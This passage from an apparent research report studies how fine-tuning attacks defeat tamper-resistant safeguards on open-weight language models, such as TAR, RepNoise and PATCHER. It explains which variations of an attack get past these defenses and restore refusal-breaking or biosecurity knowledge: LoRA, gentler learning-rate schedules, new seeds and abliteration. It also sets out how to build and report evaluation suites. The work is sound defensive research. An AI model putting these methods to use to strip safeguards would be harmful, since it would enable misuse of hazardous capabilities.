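| 10 | 89% | 26% |
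| 20 | 99% | 14% |

If an attack succeeds on 20% of seeds, testing three seeds, as in TAR's revised results, would miss it about half the time. An attacker would need five runs on average to succeed, so the defense multiplies the expected computation by five. This is a real benefit, but a small one when each run is short. The attacker can't look up a seed known to work, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no seed that consistently did best across tasks and models.

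An evaluator can also estimate the result for other numbers of attempts from the runs already completed. Dodge and colleagues plot the expected best result against the number of runs. With n results sorted from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_n, a standard estimate for the best of k is

$$\widehat{V}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

For accuracies of 28%, 30%, 33%, 45% and 62%, the average is 39.6% and the expected best of three is 50.5%. The best-of-three estimate cannot exceed the highest result observed, so it may be too low if successes are rare.

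Taking the best run can also exaggerate an attack's strength, because it favours runs that scored well by luck. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmless instructions with five seeds. After four passes through the data, the model complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Part of this range came from randomness in generating the replies, because scores also varied when the team tested the same model several times. An evaluator can reduce the problem by scoring the best run again on newly generated replies, and by attacking the undefended control with the same number of seeds. This kind of noise is much too small to explain TAR's rise from about 25% to over 60%.

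The number of attempts also matters in searches over settings. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests abliteration, which weakens refusals without fine-tuning by removing a direction associated with them from the model's activations. With 20 random configurations, a fifth of the full search, the attack reached on average 60% of the full search's success rate. From 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful one that stays within their capability limit. Because the settings change between trials, that result alone does not show how often the reported attack would succeed with a new seed.

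### Whether a new seed makes an attack held out

An attack with a new seed is technically held out if the seed counts as a dimension of variation, because it then differs from every training attack. RepNoise and TAR both show that this small change can reveal a failure. The change is also realistic, since the developer cannot choose the attacker's seed.

Repeating an attack with new seeds is better treated as a minimum standard for every test than as a separate kind of attack. It checks whether a result holds up, but leaves the training text, optimizer and update type unchanged. If each seed counted as a new attack, running TAR's 26 biosecurity attacks with three seeds each would count as 78 held-out attacks but add no new methods. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defense over several seeds, which treats the repeats as one attack.

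This standard can take a lot of computation to meet. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds when fine-tuning large models for this reason. A developer who can run each attack only once can still report the result, but should describe it as one failed attempt, not as evidence that the attack fails reliably. Evaluators should also check that different seeds produce different batches.

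## Which dimensions matter most

A change to an attack can make it more successful either because the new version is stronger and does more damage to any model, or because it is new to the defense and avoids what the defense learned to block. Ranking the dimensions requires separating these two effects, but most published comparisons measure only attack strength.

### What a ranking would need

The main effect of a dimension is the average change in the result when that dimension changes, taken over all the settings of the others. Tests that change one setting at a time can miss it, because dimensions interact. Suppose an attack leaves a model's accuracy at 30%. A gentler learning-rate schedule raises it to 32%, new text raises it to 34%, and the two changes together raise it to 60%. If h_ij is the accuracy with schedule i and text j, the main effect of the schedule and its interaction with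 the text are

$$E_{\text{schedule}}=\tfrac12\big[(h_{21}-h_{11})+(h_{22}-h_{12})\big]=14,\qquad I=h_{22}-h_{21}-h_{12}+h_{11}=24$$

Changing the schedule adds only 2 points by itself but 26 points when the text is also new. Nearly every attack in TAR's suite differs from a training attack in only one setting besides length, so a suite like it would miss the 60% result.

Separating strength from novelty also takes a control. Let h(a, D) be the harm after attack a on the defended model and h(a, U) the harm after the same attack on the undefended one. When an evaluator replaces a familiar attack with a new one, the part of the change due to novelty is roughly

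$$N=\big[h(a_{\text{new}},D)-h(a_{\text{old}},D)\big]-\big[h(a_{\text{new}},U)-h(a_{\text{old}},U)\big]$$

In PATCHER's tests, switching from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA added 42.8 points of harm on the defended model and 11.5 on the standard one. The difference, N, is 31.3 points, so novelty explains most of the increase on the defended model.

The formula can mislead when the undefended model already scores close to the maximum, because a stronger attack can then barely raise its score. The problem is extreme for knowledge restriction, where an undefended model that answers 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly has lost no knowledge that an attack could restore. A better control is the same model after ordinary unlearning, such as RMU, which suppresses the knowledge but doesn't train the model to resist tampering.

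The attacks should also use similar amounts of computation and data and try a similar number of settings, or the ranking may only reflect how much effort went into each one. *TAMPERBENCH* gives most of its attacks 40 trials each, but a trial can last from 16 to 1,024 steps, so the winning versions of two attacks may differ greatly in computation. Hossain and colleagues ran one attack, which adjusts the model's input representations without changing the weights, with fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. It did comparatively little harm to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it might have done more with the same search as the others.

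### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues made the broadest comparison of attacks. Six of their nine attacks fine-tune on harmful data, two fine-tune on harmless data, and the ninth is the attack on input representations. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, they kept the most harmful result within their capability limit. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the 21 models for the six harmful fine-tuning attacks and compares each variant with the plain attack it most resembles.

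| Attack | Mean harmfulness | Closest plain attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing instructions | 0.84 | LoRA | +0.03 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.82 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.81 | Full-parameter | −0.01 |
| Trigger phrase (backdoor) | 0.79 | LoRA | −0.02 |
| Translation into French (multilingual) | 0.76 | Full-parameter | −0.06 |
| Altered style | 0.76 | LoRA | −0.05 |

Competing instructions produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. If all nine attacks were equally good, each would come first on two or three models, so the lead of competing instructions is probably real, even though many of the models are closely related. But the lead is small, and the strongest of the six attacks scored only 0.08 higher than the weakest.

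Other choices, such as the model version and the grader, changed the scores by as much. After the harmful attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, while its base version, which lacks the later chat training, averaged 0.84. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini scored the replies against a rubric, but 0.76 when a small model trained for the task scored them.

The narrow range may partly be a ceiling effect. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defense, the average over harmful attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85, and the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. When almost any competent attack succeeds, it is hard to tell from the final score which attack was easier or needed less training.

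The order may also depend on the model. Competing instructions led LoRA by 0.89 to 0.81 on Qwen3-8B, but only by 0.88 to 0.86 on Qwen3-32B. Hossain and colleagues call their tests on larger models preliminary, and the LoRA attack in those tests used a different dataset with only 64 examples, so model size may not explain the smaller gap.

Despite its size, the comparison covers only update types and ways to present the same harmful data. The search chose the learning rate, schedule, number of steps and prompt template separately for each pairing, which makes the attacks realistic but prevents a comparison of those four settings. The main runs all used AdamW, so they don't compare optimizers either. The differences in the table estimate how update type and data presentation affect attack strength, averaged mostly over models with no added defense, and contain almost no information about novelty.

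### Seven defenses on three base models

A test of novelty needs defended models, and Hossain and colleagues built 21 of them by applying seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Four of the defenses are new here:

- CRL groups the model's activations on harmful prompts together, so that it cannot produce detailed answers to them.
- CTRL rewrites the pretraining data into text that the model finds more predictable.
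- RSN-Tune strengthens only the neurons that respond to harmful requests and have no important role in ordinary tasks.
- T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only the layers most relevant to safety.

The other three were Booster, SDD and TAR. All seven faced the same attacks and searches as the original models.

Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD made almost no difference to harmfulness after malicious attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet harmfulness after the attacks remained at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

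Some of these failures may be due to the reimplementations. The team could not get RSN-Tune to protect against harmless fine-tuning, even with the original code. For SDD, the team used a learning rate 40 times the published one because the published rate gave little defense. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data mixture damaged capability as much as CTRL did, so the settings or data were probably at fault. CRL was designed mainly against attacks on prompts and input representations, so there was less reason to expect it to resist fine-tuning.

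Testing a defense that fails against plain LoRA can't show which changes to the attack would have got around it. Most of the seven defenses failed this way, so N would be close to zero for every dimension. The TAR model released by its own developers is more informative. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and its average harmfulness after malicious attacks, scored by the small trained grader, was 0.41, compared with 0.76. TAR had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack, so part of the drop in harmfulness may be because the model is less capable. But it also refused more often after the attacks (38% compared with 10%), which poor answers alone would not explain.

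### TAR's results attack by attack

TAR's developers name two weak points in their own suite: parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some learning rates outside the training range. The average result is consistent with a few attacks doing nearly all the damage. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, a total rise of about 185 percentage points when summed over the 26 attacks. An attack that fully restored accuracy, to 70.5%, would add 42.4 points, so about 4.4 such attacks would account for the whole rise.

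The suite contains two LoRA attacks and two attacks at the unfamiliar low learning rate. If those four had succeeded completely, the other 22 would have raised accuracy by less than one point each on average. The actual gains were probably not divided so sharply between the two groups.

LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning scored almost the same on the 21 models, so an evaluator who ranked dimensions by their general strength would have put update type near the bottom and missed one of TAR's main weaknesses.

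The learning rate also affects models with no special protection. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), models trained on selected harmless examples became more harmful as the learning rate rose above 5 × 10⁻⁵, until the effect levelled off. Without an unprotected control, an evaluator could mistake this effect for a weakness in a particular defense. TAR, however, appeared weak at an unfamiliar rate that was a tenth of its lower training rate. If smaller steps usually weaken an attack but helped against TAR, the likelier explanation is that TAR had not been trained against that rate. The comparison is indirect, because the harmless-data experiments tested refusals, while the TAR attacks targeted biology knowledge.

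A novel attack may not involve fine-tuning at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning, raised attack success to three to five times its starting level across model sizes. Neither TAR nor SEAM trains against that kind of edit. However, abliteration also works on ordinary chat models, so its success against these defenses reflects its strength as well as its novelty.

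### How many different attacks a suite contains

If models that resist one attack also tend to resist another, running both adds little information. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by running 11 attacks on each of 65 models. The models were eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plus the corrected TAR model. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activations. Those six included LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers, and LoRA on harmless encyclopedia text.

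The results formed a table of 65 rows and 11 columns, in which each entry was the rise in biosecurity accuracy under one attack. The team used principal component analysis to find a small number of patterns that together reproduce most of the variation. Three patterns accounted for 89% of it. In a parallel test of jailbreaks on nine refusal-trained models, three patterns accounted for 96%, though nine models can't produce many independent patterns in any case.

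The correlations between individual attacks suggest that the finding does not justify limiting a suite to three attacks. Results for the prompt attacks correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so running five of them was close to running versions of the same test. Attacks on weights and activations had weaker and more varied correlations, and even the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably from one another.

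A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of a large suite. If every pair among k attacks has the same correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent attacks. At a correlation of 0.9, five attacks are worth 1.1 independent ones, and 26 attacks are still worth only 1.1. At a correlation of 0.3, five are worth 2.3 and 26 are worth 3.1. Adding close relatives of an existing attack therefore does very little for the average, while adding an attack of a different kind can do a lot.

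The 89% figure has further limits as a guide to fine-tuning suites. The analysis did not put the attacks on a common scale, so attacks that caused large rises in accuracy contributed most of the variation. For the best checkpoint of each method except TAR, biosecurity accuracy was 57–71% after the strongest tampering attack and 27–39% after the strongest prompt attack. A few fine-tuning attacks could therefore account for most of the total variation. Che and colleagues also weighted each model by how well it combined unlearning with general ability. Their best TAR checkpoint scored 0.09 and the best method scored 0.96, so TAR had about a tenth as much influence on the result.

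That weighting makes sense for a study of useful unlearned models, but it nearly excludes TAR, the defense for which novelty matters most. TAR was the only one of the eight methods that held up well against short fine-tuning attacks, and its highest accuracy was 36%. The details of the attack hardly mattered for the ordinary unlearning methods. A single update on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

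The team also found that tampering attacks help predict the success of prompt attacks that an evaluator has not tried. The better of the LoRA and full-parameter attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning can thus give a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract. The team also predicted the worst prompt attack from the results of four others. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised predictive accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83, and the best combinations usually included attacks from several families.

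These predictions use the results of fine-tuning attacks to predict the results of prompt attacks, so they don't show that a LoRA attack predicts the result of an untried fine-tuning attack. For TAR, full-parameter results did not predict LoRA results. A security test also has to find the one attack that succeeds, which may account for very little of the variation across 65 models. An evaluator can safely drop near-duplicates from a suite, but needs evidence from the defense under test before dropping a whole kind of fine-tuning.

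### No study has crossed all the dimensions

No published study appears to have varied data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, length, update type, prompt format and seed together on defended and undefended models. Fraser and colleagues observe that researchers usually run safety experiments on fine-tuned models only once, with fixed settings, because of the computing required, and that the effects of learning rate and optimizer are mostly unexplored. Findings conflict even on training length. One study they cite found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while another found that harm tended to increase with more passes.

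Several studies cross two dimensions. Zloczower and colleagues crossed learning rate with training length and included an undefended control for every model. Their study provides the best crossed evidence on length, although a checkpoint partway through a long run is not the same as a complete short run. Lyu and colleagues crossed training and test templates. In their LoRA attacks, Che and colleagues crossed hazardous and non-hazardous text with two sets of training settings on a small scale, but the two sets differ in learning rate, number of examples and number of steps all at once.

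Combining results from separate studies would not show which dimensions matter most. *Deep Ignorance* compares earlier fine-tuning attacks and warns in its appendix that they differ in model, data, context length, batch size and other settings. Any of these could explain a difference between two papers' results.

The compute required is not a convincing reason for the gap. Testing every combination of two settings for each of the seven dimensions other than the seed takes 2⁷ = 128 attacks. Running each attack with five seeds on one defended model and its control would take 1,280 runs. The main comparison by Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks on each of 21 models, or 6,720 trials. Those trials already vary several settings at once, so someone could use them to estimate main effects for learning rate, schedule, length and template. The estimates would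 need care, because the search program samples promising settings more often.

### A provisional ranking

The following ranking applies to defenses that train against simulated attacks. Confidence means how likely a dimension would be to keep roughly the same rank if every combination of settings across the dimensions were tested.

| Place | Dimension | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
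| 1 | Learning rate, schedule and length | A gentler schedule broke TAR in every run, and longer training raised harmfulness in all 72 runs on six other defenses | Fairly high |
| 2 | Update type | LoRA got past most of the protection of TAR and PATCHER, although it is not a stronger attack in general | Moderate |
| 3 | Training data | Harmless text defeated RepNoise and rearranged text defeated an earlier TAR, but TAR mostly withstood new biology text | Low to moderate |
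| 4 | Random seed and training code | New data orders changed some 1,000-step attacks on TAR from no recovery to over 60% accuracy, but mattered much less at 500 steps | Low |
| 5 | Prompt format | A new test format exposed knowledge in one TAR model, but few studies isolate the effect of the attacker's format | Low |
| 6 | Optimizer | Other optimizers gave no advantage in one search, and the tests on TAR used very small steps | Low |

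The top-ranked dimension has an advantage because it combines three settings. If they were ranked separately, the schedule would probably come first for TAR and the length for the six defenses that Zloczower's team tested. They still belong together in practice because all three determine how far and how abruptly the weights move, and a badly chosen value for one can hide the effect of the others.

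Training data is arguably the second most important dimension. Adding the retain-then-forget attack to TAR's training changed the result of that attack by 29 points, one of the cleanest comparisons available. The case for ranking update type higher is that changing it caused problems for both TAR and PATCHER while the text stayed the same. Qi's successful attack with harmless biology text is weaker evidence for the importance of data than it first appears, because a gentle schedule also worked with the familiar forget-set text, which suggests that the schedule was the change that mattered for TAR.

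Ranking the choice of optimizer low could easily be wrong, because no published test appears to have used SGD or Adadelta with suitable learning rates against a defense trained only against AdamW attacks.

The order would differ for other kinds of safeguard. Filtering pretraining data doesn't involve training against a simulated attack, so the relevance and amount of the attacker's text probably matter most. For ordinary refusal training, the order hardly matters because nearly every well-tuned attack succeeds. AntiDote trains against low-rank patches, so full-parameter fine-tuning is the obvious change to try first, while the same reasoning suggests trying LoRA first for TAR.

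## Assembling a suite and reporting its results

The ranking suggests which changes to try first, but an evaluator still has to turn it into a list of attacks and a few published numbers. Choices made along the way can make the same defense look strong or weak, so it helps to fix most of them before running anything. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. State the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, which methods they may use, and how much data and computation they can spend.
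2. List every attack that shaped the defense, including any that the developers used only to choose settings or compare versions.
3. Choose the levels to test in each dimension, such as three optimizers or two update types, with at least one level that the developers never used.
4. Leave one whole dimension out of the defense's training at a time, and test on that dimension.
5. Ask a second party to design some of the attacks and keep them secret until the developers have finished the defense.
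6. Run every attack on an undefended control as well.
7. Set a limit on how much general capability a successful attack may destroy.
8. Repeat every attack with several seeds.

### The attacker and the budget

The threat model determines which result matters most. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users removing a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which requires stopping any adversary from removing it. A defense can improve average-case safety without providing worst-case security. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average StrongREJECT score after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26 with the CRL defense and 0.35 without it. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without the defense. A developer could fairly claim that CRL reduces accidental damage to safeguards, but not that it resists attackers.

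The budget should be in tokens or arithmetic operations, because the number of steps means little without the batch size. *Deep Ignorance* compares earlier attacks, the longest of which had 3,000 steps but used one example per step, so it processed 3,000 examples. TAR's 500-step attacks processed as many as 64,000.

The attack budget should also be financially realistic. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defense that resists them may not be much of a barrier. They are unsure whether obtaining the training data would be a bigger obstacle than the fine-tuning itself.

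Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they note that one maliciously fine-tuned copy can spread to many users. Since those users can run such a copy without repeating the fine-tuning, the threat model should describe the most capable attacker the developer wants to stop rather than a typical one.

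Tampering without training, such as manipulating prompts or internal activations, lies outside a fine-tuning suite and needs separate tests, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues.

### Leaving out a whole dimension

Developers who can retrain their defense can test whether it protects against a kind of change that was left out of training. For example, they could leave out update type by simulating only full-parameter attacks during training, while varying the text, optimizer, schedule and format, and then testing the defense against LoRA. They could leave out the optimizer by training another version against simulated attacks that use only AdamW and testing it against attacks that use other optimizers.

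The released model can still train on every kind of attack. The results from the leave-one-out versions give a rough estimate of how well it would resist a change that nobody anticipated. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because the released model has trained on more variety, or too optimistic, because the unanticipated change could be larger than any the developers tried.

The main drawback of training leave-one-out versions is the amount of computation. TAR's defensive training ran for 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps each, or 48,000 steps. Five leave-one-out versions would take 240,000 simulated steps, eight times as many as a test of 60 attack runs with 500 steps each. A developer might therefore train them on a smaller model first. An outside evaluator who has only the finished weights can't train them and has to rely on levels that the developers' attacks did not include.

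### Covering every pair in twelve attacks

Suppose an evaluator chooses four datasets, three optimizers, three schedules, three prompt formats and two update types. Testing every combination would take

$$4\times3\times3\times3\times2=216$$

attacks, or 1,080 runs with five seeds each. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline would take only 11 attacks, but it would never combine two changes. With one more attack, the evaluator can cover every pair of levels. Software testers use the same method, called pairwise testing, when a program has too many combinations of settings to try.

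| Attack | Dataset | Optimizer | Schedule | Format | Update type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Full |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 | 2 | LoRA |
| 3 | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | Full |
| 4 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | Full |
| 5 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | LoRA |
| 6 | B | 3 | 1 | 2 | LoRA |
| 7 | C | 1 | 3 | 2 | LoRA |
| 8 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 | Full |
| 9 | C | 3 | 2 | 1 | LoRA |
| 10 | D | 1 | 1 | 2 | Full |
| 11 | D | 2 | 2 | 3 | LoRA |
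| 12 | D | 3 | 3 | 1 | Full |

The five dimensions contain 89 pairs of levels, and each pair appears in at least one attack. For example, attack 9 combines dataset C with optimizer 3, and attack 4 combines schedule 2 with full-parameter fine-tuning. A smaller suite could not cover every pair, because the four datasets and three optimizers alone form 12 pairs and each attack includes only one of them.

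With five seeds, the design takes 60 runs instead of 1,080, and running the undefended control as well doubles both numbers. The difference matters for long attacks. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. If every run took that long, 60 runs would need about 2,000 chip-hours and 1,080 runs about 37,000.

Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that depends on a combination of three settings. The 12 attacks include only 117 of the 261 possible combinations of three. Dataset, schedule and update type can be combined in 24 ways, and the suite covers half of them, so a defense that fails under just one of the 24 has an even chance of passing. Since schedule and update type rank high among the dimensions, an evaluator with more computing power could use 24 attacks to cover all 24 combinations while still covering every pair.

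The design also does little to show why a safeguard failed. If attack 5 succeeds, the cause could be the dataset, the optimizer, the schedule, the format, LoRA or some combination of them. Estimating the average effect of every level requires 11 parameters, so 12 results leave almost no data for estimating interactions. When an attack succeeds, the evaluator can look for the cause by changing the attack's settings back to familiar ones, one at a time.

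Each attack needs a suitable learning rate, or it may fail only because the optimizer's steps are too small. Searching for that rate with 40 trials for each of the 12 attacks adds 480 runs, more than the repeated seeds require. Some combinations of settings may make no sense in practice, and the evaluator must replace them without losing the pairs of settings they covered.

Finally, the design covers only the dimensions the evaluator included. *Deep Ignorance* gives an example of an interaction that a fine-tuning suite would miss. Circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, stopped the filtered models from using hazardous passages in the prompt. But no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with such a passage in the prompt.

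### Capability limits and measures of harm

The limit on capability loss affects the result, so evaluators should set it in advance. When Hossain and colleagues raised their limit from a 10% to a 20% drop in MMLU-Pro score, the worst results became more harmful, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Without a limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B they found came from a full-parameter attack that cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Reporting results under two limits would let readers see how much the limit affects them.

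A relative limit can also favour a defense that has already damaged the model. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 45% on MMLU-Pro, so a 10% drop is 4.5 points. The TAR model scores about 18%, so the same limit allows a drop of only 1.8 points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a score of 18% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but a successful attack on TAR could still exceed the limit by chance and be excluded from the results. More questions would help, as would a fixed minimum score for every model.

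A second measure of harm is probably more useful than a second measure of capability. In the same study, when an attack lowered MMLU-Pro by at least 10%, four other capability benchmarks also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. The harm measures agreed less well. Rises in StrongREJECT correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with rises on three other safety benchmarks.

For knowledge restriction, evaluators also need to check that the model isn't exploiting the test. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. An attack that raises accuracy from 25% to 46% might therefore have taught the model a shortcut like this instead of restoring its knowledge. The paper used two stricter tests. One dropped every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left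 868. The other scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

### Averages, families and the worst case

Suppose a suite contains 26 attacks on a knowledge-restriction safeguard. After 24 full-parameter attacks, accuracy is 27%, close to guessing. After two LoRA attacks it is 65%, close to the undefended model. The average is

$$\frac{24\times27\%+2\times65\%}{26}=29.9\%$$

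which suggests a defense that almost always works. An evaluator could instead average within each family of similar attacks first, and then across families. This gives (27% + 65%) / 2 = 46%. The worst case is 65%.

These numbers are invented, but averaging TAR's results over 28 attacks hid its weakness to two LoRA attacks in the same way. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should account for clusters of similar attacks when averaging and should emphasize the worst case.

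A simple average also changes when someone adds near-copies of attacks that already failed, even though the defense is no stronger.

| Summary | Original 26 attacks | After adding 26 more full-parameter attacks at 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Average over the two families | 46% | 46% |
| Worst case | 65% | 65% |

The family average depends on how the evaluator groups attacks into families. If the 24 full-parameter attacks were split into four families by optimizer, the average over all five families would fall from 46% to 34.6%. The evaluator should therefore define the families before running the attacks and publish the result for each one.

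The worst case can only rise or stay the same as the suite grows, though it doesn't depend on how the attacks are grouped. A defense tested with 10 attacks may therefore look safer than one tested with 100 just because the evaluator tried less. A fair comparison needs the same attacks and the same amount of tuning for both defenses. The worst case also depends partly on luck, so evaluators should report the strongest attack's average over seeds, its best seed, and the number of attempts.

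The average is still useful, and Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the worst case to indicate how much searching an attacker might need to do. In the invented suite, an attacker who tried the attacks in random order would need nine attempts on average to find one that works, but an attacker who had read the results would start with LoRA.

Plotting averages can also hide the worst case. *Deep Ignorance* ran two full-parameter and two LoRA attacks on each model and plotted their mean, with a shaded band of one standard deviation. With four runs, the highest result can be as much as 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, outside the band. Plotting the four runs separately would show whether one type of attack did better than the other.

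A useful report gives the worst case, the result for each family and the simple average, with the undefended control's result beside each. It should also include the table of individual attacks, so readers can calculate other summaries.

### Attacks adapted to one defense

A fixed suite applies the same attacks to every defense, but a real attacker can study the model they want to break. Evaluators therefore also need adaptive attacks. For example, Qi and colleagues chose a gentler schedule after seeing TAR's gradient spike, and a suite written before TAR existed would have included that schedule only by chance.

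An evaluator can follow the same approach with other defenses. The published training loss shows what the developers tried to prevent and what they assumed about the attacker. A few failed attacks show whether the defense blocks learning or only disrupts the training run. The evaluator designs a new attack around the weakness these reveal, tunes it on the defended model, and runs it on the control to check whether it is just a stronger attack in general.

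Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the evaluator's skill and patience. One team might break a defense in a day while another gives up after a week. The fixed suite is better for ranking defenses, while adaptive attacks are better for judging whether a particular defense can be trusted. Reports should present the two sets of results separately and state how much time and computation went into the adaptive attacks, particularly when they failed.

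### Sealed attacks and the cost of publishing

Publishing a suite lets other teams reproduce its results, find mistakes in the attacks and compare defenses. Hossain and colleagues made the code for *TAMPERBENCH* public for such reasons. But developers can train or tune a defense against any published attack, which is then no longer held out.

Keeping everything private would also cause problems. Casper and colleagues warn that the current lack of common tampering tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. If the test is secret, readers also can't check whether an attack failed because of the defense or because of a bug.

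A second party can reduce this conflict by sealing some of the attacks. It designs them without the developers and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. The developers then hand over the finished weights. After the test, the second party publishes the attacks, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

Sealed attacks also become less informative with repeated use, because each result the developers learn can influence their next version. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals less than a full table of scores, but the second party will still need new attacks after a few rounds.

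Publication could also save attackers the search for good settings. This risk is probably small for ordinary fine-tuning, since its methods are already public. Hazardous training text is more sensitive. According to *Deep Ignorance*, people must register to download WMDP's biology forget set, and the team removed material about biological threats from the prompts it published. A suite's developers can likewise publish its code and design while restricting access to the hazardous datasets.

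### What developers report

Few developers publish even a simple version of such a test. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tampering evaluations, and none of the ten families' documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. The researchers caution that developers may have done work they did not report.

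The most widely used models usually come with no claims about tamper resistance to check. The gap that the same review found between developers' claims and outside tests therefore comes mostly from research on experimental defenses.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss differs from tests of tamper-resistant safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and for cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that other open-weight models already provide. These results contributed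 to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This approach avoids the problem of overfitting to training attacks because it measures what an attacker could do once the safeguard is gone. However, *Deep Ignorance* notes that the study did not report the number of examples, the number of steps or the batch size, so outsiders cannot judge how hard OpenAI tried. The conclusion also depends on which other models are available for comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

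Some developers now support stronger risk management in principle. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 report mentioned no tampering evaluation, but the company helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. That framework recommends more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight models because developers cannot control a model after release.

Some outside evaluations don't involve fine-tuning, including tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this area as of June 2026, scored lower. According to TechInformed, government agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If a model already attempts harmful tasks as released, a fine-tuning attack can do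 little to reduce its refusals further.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to restrict the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report.

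The results Constantin describes compare two trained versions and include no adversarial fine-tuning. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the results don't show how easily an attacker could regain those points. Moonshot could test this by fine-tuning the restricted model on exploit-related text and measuring how much training it takes to reach 90.5%. The unrestricted version, which the company has already trained, would serve as the control.
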